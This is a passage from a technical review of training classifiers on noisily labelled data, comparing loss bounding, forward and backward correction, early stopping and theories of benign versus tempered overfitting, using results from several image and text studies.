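For two classes, B is 0.50 at 20% noise and 0.67 at 40%. For ten classes and 40% noise it is 1.55.

The method replaces the average loss on each batch of training examples with its distance from B:

bounded loss = |average loss − B|

While the average loss is above B, training proceeds as usual. Once it falls below B, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss. The bound works with forward correction and with other losses, and it requires only the overall noise rate rather than all of T.

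Forward correction does not prevent memorisation because the minimum it sets on the loss is lower than B. With two classes and 40% noise, a network that predicts every true class has a loss of about 0.67, and chance variation in the number of wrong labels among 50,000 images changes that loss by less than 0.001. A training loss clearly below 0.67 is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, and the bound prevents the loss from staying there.

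Toner and Storkey trained networks with and without the bound, for the same number of epochs, and measured their accuracy on clean test images. In the last row, the wrong labels come only from the same group of similar classes, such as different kinds of fish:

| Training set | Uncorrected | Uncorrected, bounded | Forward | Forward, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 76.9% | 84.5% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
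| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 59.9% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 52.3% | 50.9% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 35.3% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% within groups | 42.4% | 34.7% | 41.4% | 43.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the bound alone raises accuracy by 16 points, about as much as forward correction alone. Much of forward correction's benefit there may therefore come from slowing memorisation, which other methods can do without knowing T. But adding forward correction to the bounded loss gains another 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, so neither fully replaces the other. These gains would not appear with unlimited data, because symmetric noise at this rate leaves the most probable class unchanged.

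The last row shows what happens when the noise is less random than the bound assumes. Toner and Storkey chose symmetric noise as the worst case because it has the highest entropy for a given noise rate. If the errors in the last row are spread evenly over the four other classes in each group, the entropy is 1.23, but the formula for 100 classes gives 2.51. The bound then stops training while the network still has much to learn, and accuracy without correction falls by almost 8 points. Forward correction was less sensitive in this experiment and still gained 2.4 points, although it lost about one point at a noise rate of 20% within groups.

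Across all the losses and datasets Toner and Storkey tested, the bound raised accuracy in 82% of cases. When they varied the assumed noise rate in two experiments with 40% noise, accuracy peaked near the true rate. Slightly overestimating the rate often gave slightly higher accuracy than using the true rate, probably because some images are ambiguous, which adds to the entropy. For the same reason, they warn that the bound may be too low for data with a lot of inherent uncertainty, such as medical records. They leave combining the bound with backward correction to future work.

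The bound also limits the average loss but not which labels the network fits. With two classes and 20% noise, a forward-corrected network reaches the bound of 0.50 if it predicts every true class with certainty. It reaches the same average if it memorises 41% of the labels and gives both classes equal probability on the rest. Like early stopping, the method works to the extent that the network learns general patterns before it fits individual errors.

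Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that bounding the loss and stopping early are about equally effective when the true T is known. On CIFAR-10, the bounded forward loss reached 90.4% accuracy at 50% symmetric noise and 71.7% at 80%, within half a point of forward correction with early stopping. On CIFAR-100, the bounded loss reached 55.8% and 27.4%, and early stopping 56.0% and 27.8%. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 clean images to choose the stopping epoch, but the bounded loss does not need them.

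The paper's own method adds a loss term instead of bounding the loss or stopping training early. When the reverse posterior, which forward correction already computes, favours a class other than the recorded label, the added term pushes that class's score above its strongest competitor. The push is stronger the further the class is ahead of the next most probable one. After all 200 epochs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% at 50% noise and 75.4% at 80%, higher than with either the bound or early stopping. With 40% asymmetric noise, the method raised the accuracy of full-length forward correction from 87.5% to 90.2%.

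## When memorising wrong labels harms predictions on new data

The argument that label noise does not harm flexible models assumed unlimited data, where no network can fit every label. Another argument applies to finite training sets, where a network can memorise every wrong label. If each mislabelled photograph changes the network's predictions only for almost identical photographs, nearly all predictions on new data remain accurate. Loss correction can then improve accuracy only slightly.

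Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, constructs a learner that behaves this way. Each input has 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features and one informative feature, whose eight possible values determine the true class. Noise flips 20% of the labels for half of the inputs and 10% for the other half. The learner stores its training set in a table and returns the recorded label, right or wrong, for any input in the table. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature, and a single wrong label almost never changes that vote.

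Nikolaou compared this learner with four standard methods on 4,096 examples. All five fitted practically every training label, but their excess errors over the Bayes classifier differed widely:

| Learner | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Table with majority vote | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5% |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1% |

Nikolaou also proves that every model that fits all its training labels stores the same amount of information about the random errors, about 2,400 bits in this example, so the amount memorised cannot explain the differences in the table. These differences come from how much a prediction at a new input depends on which wrong labels the sample contains. The constructed learner has an unusual advantage because it is built to use the relevant feature, whereas a network has to find that feature from the noisy labels.

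### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their average test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches that of the Bayes classifier, and catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes. Overfitting is tempered if the error settles between the two.

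They illustrate this with curves that pass through every noisy sample of a smooth function of one variable. A benign curve follows the true function except for a thin spike at each noisy point. A tempered curve joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so each error also distorts the stretch on either side. A catastrophic curve is a single polynomial of very high degree, which swings wildly between the points.

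Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the label of the most similar training example, overfits in a tempered way. Suppose every image has one clear class, noise flips 20% of the labels, and the training set is so large that the nearest neighbour always has the same true class. The copied label is then wrong 20% of the time. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the region of inputs affected by each wrong label shrinks at the same rate as the number of wrong labels grows. Overfitting is benign only if the regions shrink faster than that.

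A vote among several neighbours reduces the error. With two classes, it is wrong this often:

| Neighbours in the vote | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 2% |

If the number of neighbours stays fixed as the data grow, the method is still tempered. If the number grows slowly, for instance with the logarithm of the sample size, the error approaches the lowest possible error.

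Mallinar and colleagues found that fully trained networks behave more like a single nearest neighbour than like a vote among a growing number of neighbours. They trained wide residual networks to fit all the labels of a two-class version of CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles, with different noise rates and sample sizes. Error on clean test images rose with the noise rate and settled above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, it rose by about one percentage point for each point of noise, as it does for a single nearest neighbour. Toner and Storkey's uncorrected networks also had test errors close to the noise rate on CIFAR-10.

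Three-layer networks that fitted a few flipped labels made mistakes on new inputs even in a trivial task where every input had the same true class. Larger samples did not remove these mistakes.

### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2016 that image networks can fit completely random labels. A year later, *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* reported that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. If that order holds, then for part of training the network has learned the task but has not yet memorised the wrong labels.

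Mallinar and colleagues observed this period directly. They trained a network on noisy numbers whose true value was always 1. Its test error fell almost to the lowest possible value while the training loss was still above the level of the noise. A model can get below that level only by fitting noise, and once the training loss did, the test error rose for the rest of training. Toner and Storkey's bound on the loss reverses the gradient at this point.

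Early stopping ends training before test error rises. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks on a two-class set of house-number digits and found that, with training stopped at the best moment, test error approached zero as they added data, even at sizeable noise rates. Training the same networks until they fitted every label left an error roughly proportional to the noise, which more data did not remove.

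Practitioners usually use held-out examples to choose when to stop training, because the training data don't show the best epoch. Held-out examples with noisy labels can still work if the noise is symmetric, but asymmetric noise can lead practitioners to choose the wrong epoch.

Early-learning regularisation, which Sheng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the same order without ending training. For each training image, it keeps a running average of the network's past predictions. It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

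λ × ln(1 − agreement)

Here λ is a weight, and the agreement is the sum over classes of the current probability times the running average. The term is lowest when the network keeps making the same predictions. Suppose the average gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the incorrect recorded label 0.1. If the network switches to 0.9 for the incorrect label, its cross-entropy falls by 2.20, but the logarithm rises from −1.71 to −0.20. For λ above about 1.45, the switch raises the total loss. The method needs no estimate of T, but it also preserves any early mistakes.

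### Why the number of dimensions matters

In theory, overfitting can be benign or harmful, depending on how the number of dimensions compares with the number of examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, study a linear classifier on two clouds of points, one per class, with p dimensions and therefore p weights. Earlier work had found benign overfitting when p grows faster than the number of examples n. Wen and colleagues keep the ratio p/n fixed and prove that, with noisy labels, the error of a classifier that fits every label does not vanish as n grows. The error does vanish if the labels are clean, or if they are noisy but training stops early.

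A rough calculation shows why the ratio of dimensions p to examples n matters. To fit one wrong label, training adds a multiple of that input to the weights. The random parts of two inputs are almost perpendicular in many dimensions, so an adjustment that changes the score at its own input by 1 changes it at another input by only about 1/√p. A noise rate of ρ requires ρn such adjustments, and their effects at a new input have random signs and add up to about √(ρn/p). At 20% noise, this total is 0.32 for two dimensions per example and 0.03 for 200. Adding examples does not reduce the total unless p grows faster than n.

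In networks, the number of weights is separate from the number of input dimensions, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy. Wen and colleagues' experiments nevertheless agree with it. They trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. The best accuracy during training was about the same at every width, but final accuracy rose with width, so wider networks lost less by fitting the wrong labels. A residual network trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90 reached its best test loss in the middle of training. That is weaker evidence of harm, because test loss can rise when a network becomes overconfident, even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

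Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that overfitting is harmful when the number of input dimensions is fixed, as it is when a network is made wider but its images stay the same size. They consider functions that predict a number, fit every noisy training value exactly and are close to the smoothest functions that can do so. The excess error of these functions stays above a positive constant even with unlimited data.

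In their proof, Karhadkar and colleagues first build a function that fits the training data from separate bumps around the points, which limits how rough the smoothest fitting function can be. They then show that many noisy points lie far enough from their neighbours that a function no rougher than this limit cannot return to the correct value immediately next to them. Each of these points therefore causes wrong predictions in a surrounding region whose size is comparable to the gap between examples. The constant may be very small, however, and the theorem does not apply to functions with sufficiently thin spikes or establish that trained networks are smooth enough for it to apply.

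Mallinar and colleagues calculate how the harm changes with dimension for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input. For two common types of kernel, including one that describes infinitely wide networks, the excess squared error with unlimited training data is about the noise variance divided by the number of dimensions d. Overfitting is tempered at every fixed d, but in 100 dimensions it adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the error. For two-layer networks, Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof by Kornowski and colleagues (2023) that overfitting is benign when d is above roughly n² ln n. Ignoring constants, benign overfitting on 50,000 images would require about 27 billion dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

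Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, bound the damage for deep networks whose weights are drawn at random, without training, from all the settings that fit the training labels. If a much smaller network can represent the true function, the error on new inputs is at most about the network's width times the share of corrupted labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This holds because a small correct network, with a narrow spike added for each wrong label, corresponds to a very large number of settings of the bigger network. An error proportional to the noise is the tempered pattern, but the true error could be lower than this upper limit. The bound is also weak in practice, since at a width of 100, a noise rate of 1% already brings the product to 100%.

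### Large networks that do not get worse

The strongest experimental case against early stopping comes from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026). They trained a network on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. During training, they tracked the network's error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of cars whose random label it had not yet fitted.

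The models had about 1, 10 or 100 trainable parameters per training image. They ranged from a convolutional network with fixed random features, through two-, four- and six-layer networks, to residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained every model with squared error and averaged about 30 runs of each. They trained only the output layer of the fixed-feature model, for up to a trillion steps on the full training set. They trained all layers of the other networks for 1,500 epochs, without data augmentation (random changes to the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

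In the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the models fitted the cars. The larger and deeper networks showed essentially no such rise. They reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, so stopping training early would have had no visible benefit.

Memorisation is unusually easy to contain in this design because a network can treat cars separately from cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs instead. With squared error, the deeper networks at the two larger sizes again did best after fitting all the random labels. They then deteriorated less than the shallow models, although some still finished visibly above their best error. With cross-entropy and data augmentation, all five trainable architectures stayed close to their best test error.

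Other controls, all with randomly labelled cars, varied the training procedure. With cross-entropy loss and data augmentation, test error stayed flat for up to 2,000 epochs in networks with about 440 parameters per image. The contrast between deep and shallow networks persisted across different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. For one residual network, test error also stayed near its lowest value with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images and with up to 80% random labels.

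Label noise can do harm even when the test error curve is flat. Test error settled at substantially different levels in these controls, and a larger share of random labels left fewer correctly labelled cats and dogs to learn from. The experiments compare a network with itself at earlier epochs, whereas the definition of benign overfitting compares it with the Bayes classifier. A network with a flat curve at a high error could therefore still show tempered rather than benign overfitting.

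### Three kernel regimes

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then give an exact theory for a simpler model in which fitting every random label can be optimal. The true class follows a linear rule in many dimensions, a share ε of the labels is random, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The model is a kernel method, whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. In this limit, and apart from a constant that does not affect the errors, the similarities between training inputs form the matrix

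u² × linear similarities + v² × identity matrix

The linear part carries information from one input to another, so the model can use it to learn the rule. The identity part reflects only an input's similarity to itself, so it lets the model fit a label without changing predictions elsewhere, like the thin spikes in benign overfitting.

The outcome depends on whether u/v is above or below the threshold

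c = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

which is 1.03 for 10% random labels, 0.83 for 20% and 0.44 for 50%.

| Ratio u/v | Test error during training | Result of fitting every label |
|---|---|---|
| Above c | Falls, then rises | Worse than stopping early |
| Below c | Falls to the end | Best for this kernel, but worse than at c |
| Equal to c | Falls to the end | Lowest error for any of these kernels at any time |

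Above the threshold, the model has to distort the shared rule to fit the random labels. Below it, the model fits too much of the data label by label and learns the rule less well. When a larger share of the labels is random, the identity part has to be stronger for memorisation to be harmless. The threshold does not depend on the number of examples per dimension.

The benefit of stopping early can be small even above the threshold. For one kernel with c at 26% random labels, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's map of the benefit marks levels between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. A kernel above the threshold reaches the same lowest error at the end of training, without fitting the labels exactly, if the loss includes a suitable penalty on complicated functions, so memorisation is not what produces that error. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not claim that deep networks learn such a similarity measure,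 and they leave open how deep networks avoid the late rise in error.

### Why one study finds a late collapse and another does not

Feng and colleagues' 18-layer network lost its early advantage from correction after long training, whereas Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's deep networks, trained without correction, lost almost nothing. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Feng and colleagues | Boncoraglio and Zdeborová |
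|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 7,000, or 1,536 to 9,216 in controls |
| Classes | 10 or 100 | 2 |
| Wrong labels in the tested classes | 20% to 90% under symmetric noise | None, or 10% in one control |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, with and without correction | Squared error, or cross-entropy in controls |
| Longest training | 800 epochs | 2,000 epochs |
| Weight decay | Yes | No |

The figure is 10% because a fifth of the labels in the control were random, and with two classes half of the random labels are correct.

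The loss probably does not explain the disagreement, because the flat curves also appeared with cross-entropy. Nor does network size, because Feng and colleagues' architecture has about 11 million parameters, or some 220 per image, which is within the range Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested. Training length is harder to compare. With more images per epoch, Feng and colleagues' network trained for more than 300,000 steps, compared with 82,500 in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment. But the latter's networks had already fitted all the random labels, and their test error had levelled off.

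The number of classes may contribute, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class and many similar classes. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Mallinar and colleagues found lasting harm with two classes. In their experiment, however, the mislabelled images were of the same kinds as the test images.

The most likely explanation is therefore the rate of wrong labels among images similar to the test images. A new cat has few close neighbours among randomly labelled cars, so the control with up to 80% random labels is weak evidence about the effect of mislabelled cats. Mallinar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their networks' lasting error grew with the noise rate. It is still an inference, and testing it would require raising the share of wrong labels among the cats and dogs from 10% to 40% or more while leaving everything else unchanged. Weight decay and the learning-rate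 schedule also differ between the studies, and neither isolates their effect.

### What memorisation leaves for correction to do

If overfitting is benign and the noise leaves the most probable class unchanged, the noise causes no lasting loss of accuracy for correction to remove, though correction could still reduce the number of examples needed. If the noise changes the most probable class, even benign overfitting leads to wrong predictions, because the predictions approach the most probable noisy label. In the clothing example, only 40% of hoodies and 5% of windbreakers are labelled "hoodie", so Nikolaou's table with a majority vote would classify almost every new hoodie as a windbreaker. A learner that knew T could use the same counts and predict "hoodie" whenever more than 22.5% of the labels are "hoodie".

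With tempered overfitting, wrong labels worsen predictions on new data even when the training set is large, so there is room for improvement even under symmetric noise. Correction alone does not bring this improvement, because under symmetric noise below the threshold, a network that memorises every label makes the same training predictions with or without it. The improvement has to come from stopping early, bounding the loss, or using a model that pools similar images. Correction can add to it for as long as it slows the fitting of wrong labels.

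If test error stays flat as a network memorises more wrong labels, slowing memorisation would not improve predictions, so this reason for correction does not apply. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not train with a corrected loss, so their results do not show whether correction would have lowered the level at which test error settled.

Calibration can get worse even when accuracy does not. In the cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling after the networks had fitted every random label, because their scores for the recorded labels continued to grow. If scores on new images also grow, confidence rises while accuracy stays the same. Forward correction does not prevent this if training continues.

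## Measured gains from correction in image and text classification

Loss correction can raise accuracy by undoing the effect of noise that changes the most probable class, or by helping a network make better use of a finite sample. Patrini and colleagues expected the second benefit, but their experiments contain both. One can separate the two by asking, for each experiment, whether uncorrected training would have been just as accurate with unlimited data.

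### Gains where unlimited data would have been enough

Patrini and colleagues added the label noise themselves, so they knew the true T. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST's handwritten digits and residual networks of 14, 32 and 44 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For text, they trained two networks to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. One used word embeddings (a learned list of numbers for each word), and the other added an LSTM, a layer that reads the words in order.

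Their symmetric noise rates were 10% and 20%, far below the threshold at which the most probable class changes. Uncorrected training on unlimited data would therefore have matched correction in accuracy, and any gain must come from the limits of the sample, the training or the network:

| Data and network | Symmetric noise | Uncorrected | Forward, true T | Backward, true T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
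| MNIST | 20% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| IMDB, embeddings | 10% | 84.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 10% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | 20% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 20% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 20% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 55.1% |

The MNIST and IMDB figures are averages of five runs, but Patrini and colleagues ran each CIFAR setting only once because the networks took so long to train. Without added noise, T is the identity matrix and forward correction is the same as uncorrected training, so differences between the two give a rough estimate of chance variation. The 32-layer network scored 90.1% in one of these runs and 91.2% in the other. Its 1.1-point gain from correction under symmetric noise is no larger than this difference, and the 14-layer network's 1.9-point gain is only modest evidence that correction helps.

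The gain on CIFAR-100 is much harder to attribute to chance. Noise lowered uncorrected accuracy from 68.5% to 57.9%, and forward correction recovered 6.1 of the 10.6 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that correction helps when data are finite. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so one would expect a finite-sample benefit to be largest there. But the two data sets differ in other ways, and no experiment in the paper varies only the amount of data.

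Backward correction did worse than no correction in five of the six rows, even though it used the exact T. With unlimited data it would have matched the clean result, so its poor performance is a finite-sample effect. This fits the earlier analysis, in which inverting T magnifies the random variation in the labels. Whether "optimising the corrected objective directly" helped or hurt therefore depended on which corrected objective Patrini and colleagues used.

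Another test used mild asymmetric noise, which moved 20% of the labels in some classes to a similar class, for example from bird to airplane. With unlimited data, training without correction would almost have sufficed here too, because the noise changes the most probable class only for ambiguous images, such as those with a probability between 0.5 and 0.625 of showing a bird rather than an airplane. Forward correction gained 0.2 points on MNIST, 1.3 and 0.9 on CIFAR-10, and 4.6 on CIFAR-100 (63.5% to 68.1%). The pattern was much the same under symmetric noise.

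### Where the large gains come from

The paper's most striking results come from its highest noise rates. In the image experiments, the noise changed 60% of the labels in each affected class to one other class. An uncorrected network with unlimited data would then learn to label even clear images of birds as airplanes, as with the hoodies in the earlier clothing example. The noise affects five of the ten classes in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and every class in CIFAR-100. If all images were clear, such a network's accuracy would approach about 50% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100.

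| Data and network | Uncorrected, unlimited clear images | Uncorrected, measured | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 50% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 14 layers | about 50% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | about 50% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 44 layers | 0% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

The accuracies measured without correction are all above these limits, so they would probably have fallen with more data of the same kind. Gains of 27 to 51 points show that correction is valuable when noise changes the most probable class, but they are not evidence about finite samples.

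This noise is also less severe than 60% sounds for a learner that knows T. In CIFAR-100, each class loses 60% of its labels to the next class in its group, so changing every label to the class before it makes 60% of the labels correct. Memorisation then does less harm too, because a fully trained forward-corrected network approaches a lookup table that makes exactly this change.

In the IMDB experiment with 40% noise, 40% of positive reviews are labeled negative and 5% of negative reviews are labeled positive, the same rates that moved the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 in the earlier example. Forward correction raised accuracy from 58.1% to 80.9% with word embeddings and from 71.4% to 84.7% with the LSTM. Some of this gain would remain with unlimited data, because the noise changes the best decision for reviews whose sentiment is uncertain. But some of it would probably disappear. With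 unlimited data, flexible networks trained without correction would all reach the same accuracy, determined by the noise and the reviews. The two uncorrected networks differ by 13 points, so at least one must have been far from that limit because of its training, its finite sample or its limited capacity.

### What estimating T cost

The gains reported so far were measured using the true T. When Patrini and colleagues estimated T from the noisy labels, forward correction under symmetric noise ranged from 1.1 points worse than no correction to 1.3 points better. On CIFAR-100, the gain fell from 6.1 points with the true T to 0.7 with the estimate.

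At the highest noise rates, estimating T lowered the accuracy of forward correction by between 0.5 points (IMDB with the LSTM) and 52.5 points (CIFAR-100), with a median of about 10. Patrini and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to high noise and too few images per class. Their estimator may also be a cause. It searches for a near-certain example of each class, and the search fails when another class carries that class's label more often than the class itself does. If 60% of cats carry the label "dog" and only 40% of dogs do, the search for a dog finds a cat. The estimated T then has the two classes swapped, even if the estimates of the noisy posterior are perfect.

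This account predicts the size of the losses fairly well. On MNIST the noise changes 2 to 7, 3 to 8, and 7 to 1, and swaps 5 and 6. The search picks the wrong digit for 5, 6 and 7, and it cannot tell 2 from 7 because it finds a 2 for both. A network that gets the other six digits right and guesses between 2 and 7 for each 2 would be about 65% accurate, and forward correction with the estimated T scored 64.9%. On CIFAR-10 the search swaps only cats and dogs, and the loss was about 10 points. On CIFAR-100 the search fails for every class, and the gain disappeared entirely. Patrini and colleagues' comparison of true and estimated T at these rates therefore tests the estimator outside the conditions it needs, and provides little evidence about estimation when most labels are right.

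### A small gain on real label errors

Patrini and colleagues also tested correction on Clothing1M, whose labels come from sellers' descriptions, using a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They computed T from the images with clean labels, so the weaknesses of their estimator did not affect the results. Accuracy rose from 68.94% without correction to 69.13% with backward correction and 69.84% with forward correction.

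The test set has 10,000 images, so each of these figures has a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. The 0.9-point gain could be real, but the experiment does not establish that. It also does not separate the two ways correction can help, because sellers' errors depend on the garment pictured and nobody knows how often those errors change the most probable class.

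Clean labels improved accuracy far more than correction did. The same network reached 75.19% when Patrini and colleagues trained it on only the 50,000 clean images, though they also used data augmentation and stronger weight decay. They got their best result, 80.38%, by training with forward correction on the million noisy images and then continuing on the clean ones. They did not have time to continue training the uncorrected network on the clean images, so this result does not show how much correction contributed.

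*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) copied the 69.84% from the original paper, and Feng and colleagues list the same number, so the figure in all three papers appears to come from one training run. The two later papers list slightly different uncorrected baselines, 69.21% and 69.03% respectively. Feng and colleagues also list 71.0% for T-revision and 71.5% for Dual T, the two methods that improve the estimate of T. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels and uses no information about the noise, reaches 71.3%.

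### Best epoch or last epoch

Feng and colleagues' benchmark table seems to contradict the gain on CIFAR-100. Under symmetric noise, forward correction and uncorrected training differ by at most half a point on both CIFAR data sets at every noise rate from 20% to 90%. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, forward correction is 2.2 points better.

These figures match those of Li and colleagues in all nine settings, so they very probably come from that paper, which reports two accuracies for each method. One is the highest test accuracy in any of 300 epochs, and the other is the average over the last ten. Feng and colleagues' rows are the best-epoch figures. The last-epoch figures look different:

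| Data and noise | Uncorrected, best | Forward, best | Uncorrected, last | Forward, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 79.4% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 63.3% | 26.1% | 26.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 62.0% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 46.7% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
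| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 85.0% | 87.2% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

Choosing the best epoch by test accuracy amounts to perfect early stopping, which requires clean test labels. This choice removes most of the harm from memorisation for both methods. If forward correction helps under symmetric noise mainly by slowing memorisation, comparing best epochs would hide the benefit.

But the last-epoch figures hardly differ under symmetric noise either. This conflicts with Toner and Storkey's result on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, where the forward-corrected network was 15 points more accurate than an uncorrected one trained for as long. Li and colleagues do not say whether they supplied the true matrix T. If they instead estimated it from a network that had memorised its labels, correction would have changed little, which could explain the discrepancy.

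The best-epoch row itself may also be wrong. In seven of eight symmetric settings, it matches to a tenth of a point the row for bootstrapping, a different method that mixes each label with the network's own prediction. This match is unlikely to be due to chance and could be the result of a copying error.

Results for nominally the same method also vary widely between papers. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, Zhang and colleagues report 89.1% accuracy for forward correction with the true T after 200 epochs, while Li and colleagues report 59.4% at the end of training. Both used the same 18-layer residual network design. This 30-point gap is larger than almost any difference between training with and without forward correction, so only comparisons within one paper can measure the gain.

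The asymmetric row is more informative. With 40% noise, most labels in each class are still right, so unlimited data would be enough to classify clear images without correction, and most CIFAR-10 images are clear. Yet forward correction gained 2.2 points at the best epoch and 10.8 at the end of training.

Two mechanisms from earlier sections can explain this. Knowing T lowers the share of "deer" labels needed to recognise a deer. If the noise labels 40% of deer as horses but never mislabels horses, a learner that pools seven similar photographs of deer gets the class right 90% of the time with T and 71% without it. Forward correction also slows the fitting of wrong labels. If both networks had fully memorised the training labels, they would make the same predictions on the training images, so the corrected network's lead of 10.8 points after 300 epochs suggests that it had not fully memorised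 them.

### Features learned without the noisy labels

All these networks used noisy labels to learn both which image features to use and how to classify images from them. A network can instead learn its features from other data and use the noisy labels only to fit a final linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues did this with DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They kept its features fixed and fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the noisy labels, without correction or data augmentation. They chose the regression's settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels.

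Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10N's "aggregate" labels are the workers' majority votes (9% wrong), and its "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one (40% wrong). Zhu and colleagues also replaced the ordinary loss with four alternatives designed to handle noise or improve generalisation: mean absolute error and the sigmoid loss, both of which tolerate symmetric noise; early-learning regularisation; and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss.

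| Labels | Ordinary loss | Mean absolute error | Sigmoid | Early-learning | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 99.25% | 99.27% | 99.26% | 99.09% | 99.09% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 98.69% | 99.04% | 98.86% | 98.49% | 97.66% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 95.71% | 95.55% | 96.66% | 95.60% | 95.47% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 92.85% | 90.68% | 92.82% | 89.99% | 89.97% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17% | 82.55% | 82.03% | 82.75% | 82.85% |

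No alternative beat the ordinary loss by as much as a point, and on CIFAR-100N all four were worse. None of them uses T, so the comparison does not test loss correction. On the aggregate labels, the ordinary loss is within 0.6 points of its accuracy with clean labels, so correction could add almost nothing. On the worst labels the gap is 3.5 points, close to the share of images for which Zhu and colleagues estimated that noise changes the most probable class. On CIFAR-100N the gap is almost 10 points, the largest in their table, so correction could help most there if someone could estimate T for 100 classes.

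Zhu and colleagues compare these results with those of the leading methods on a public leaderboard for the same labels. The best leaderboard results were 97.65% on the aggregate labels and 73.79% on CIFAR-100N, both below the linear classifier, and 96.34% on the worst labels, slightly above it. The comparison shows how much good features help, but not that ignoring noise is better than handling it, because the leaderboard results did not use DINOv2.

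Ignoring the noise worked well for a linear classifier on fixed features, but the advantage disappears when the noisy labels can change the high-capacity network that produces those features. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier on a smaller version of DINOv2, then continued training the whole network. The continued training raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst human labels and from 72.5% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100N.

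### Correction on fixed features

Feng and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the fixed features of a pretrained network, once with forward correction and once without, a comparison that Zhu and colleagues left out. Because both classifiers used the same features, any difference in their results is due to correction. Correction clearly improved accuracy at high noise rates but made little difference at low ones. Calibration improved steadily, even where accuracy barely changed.

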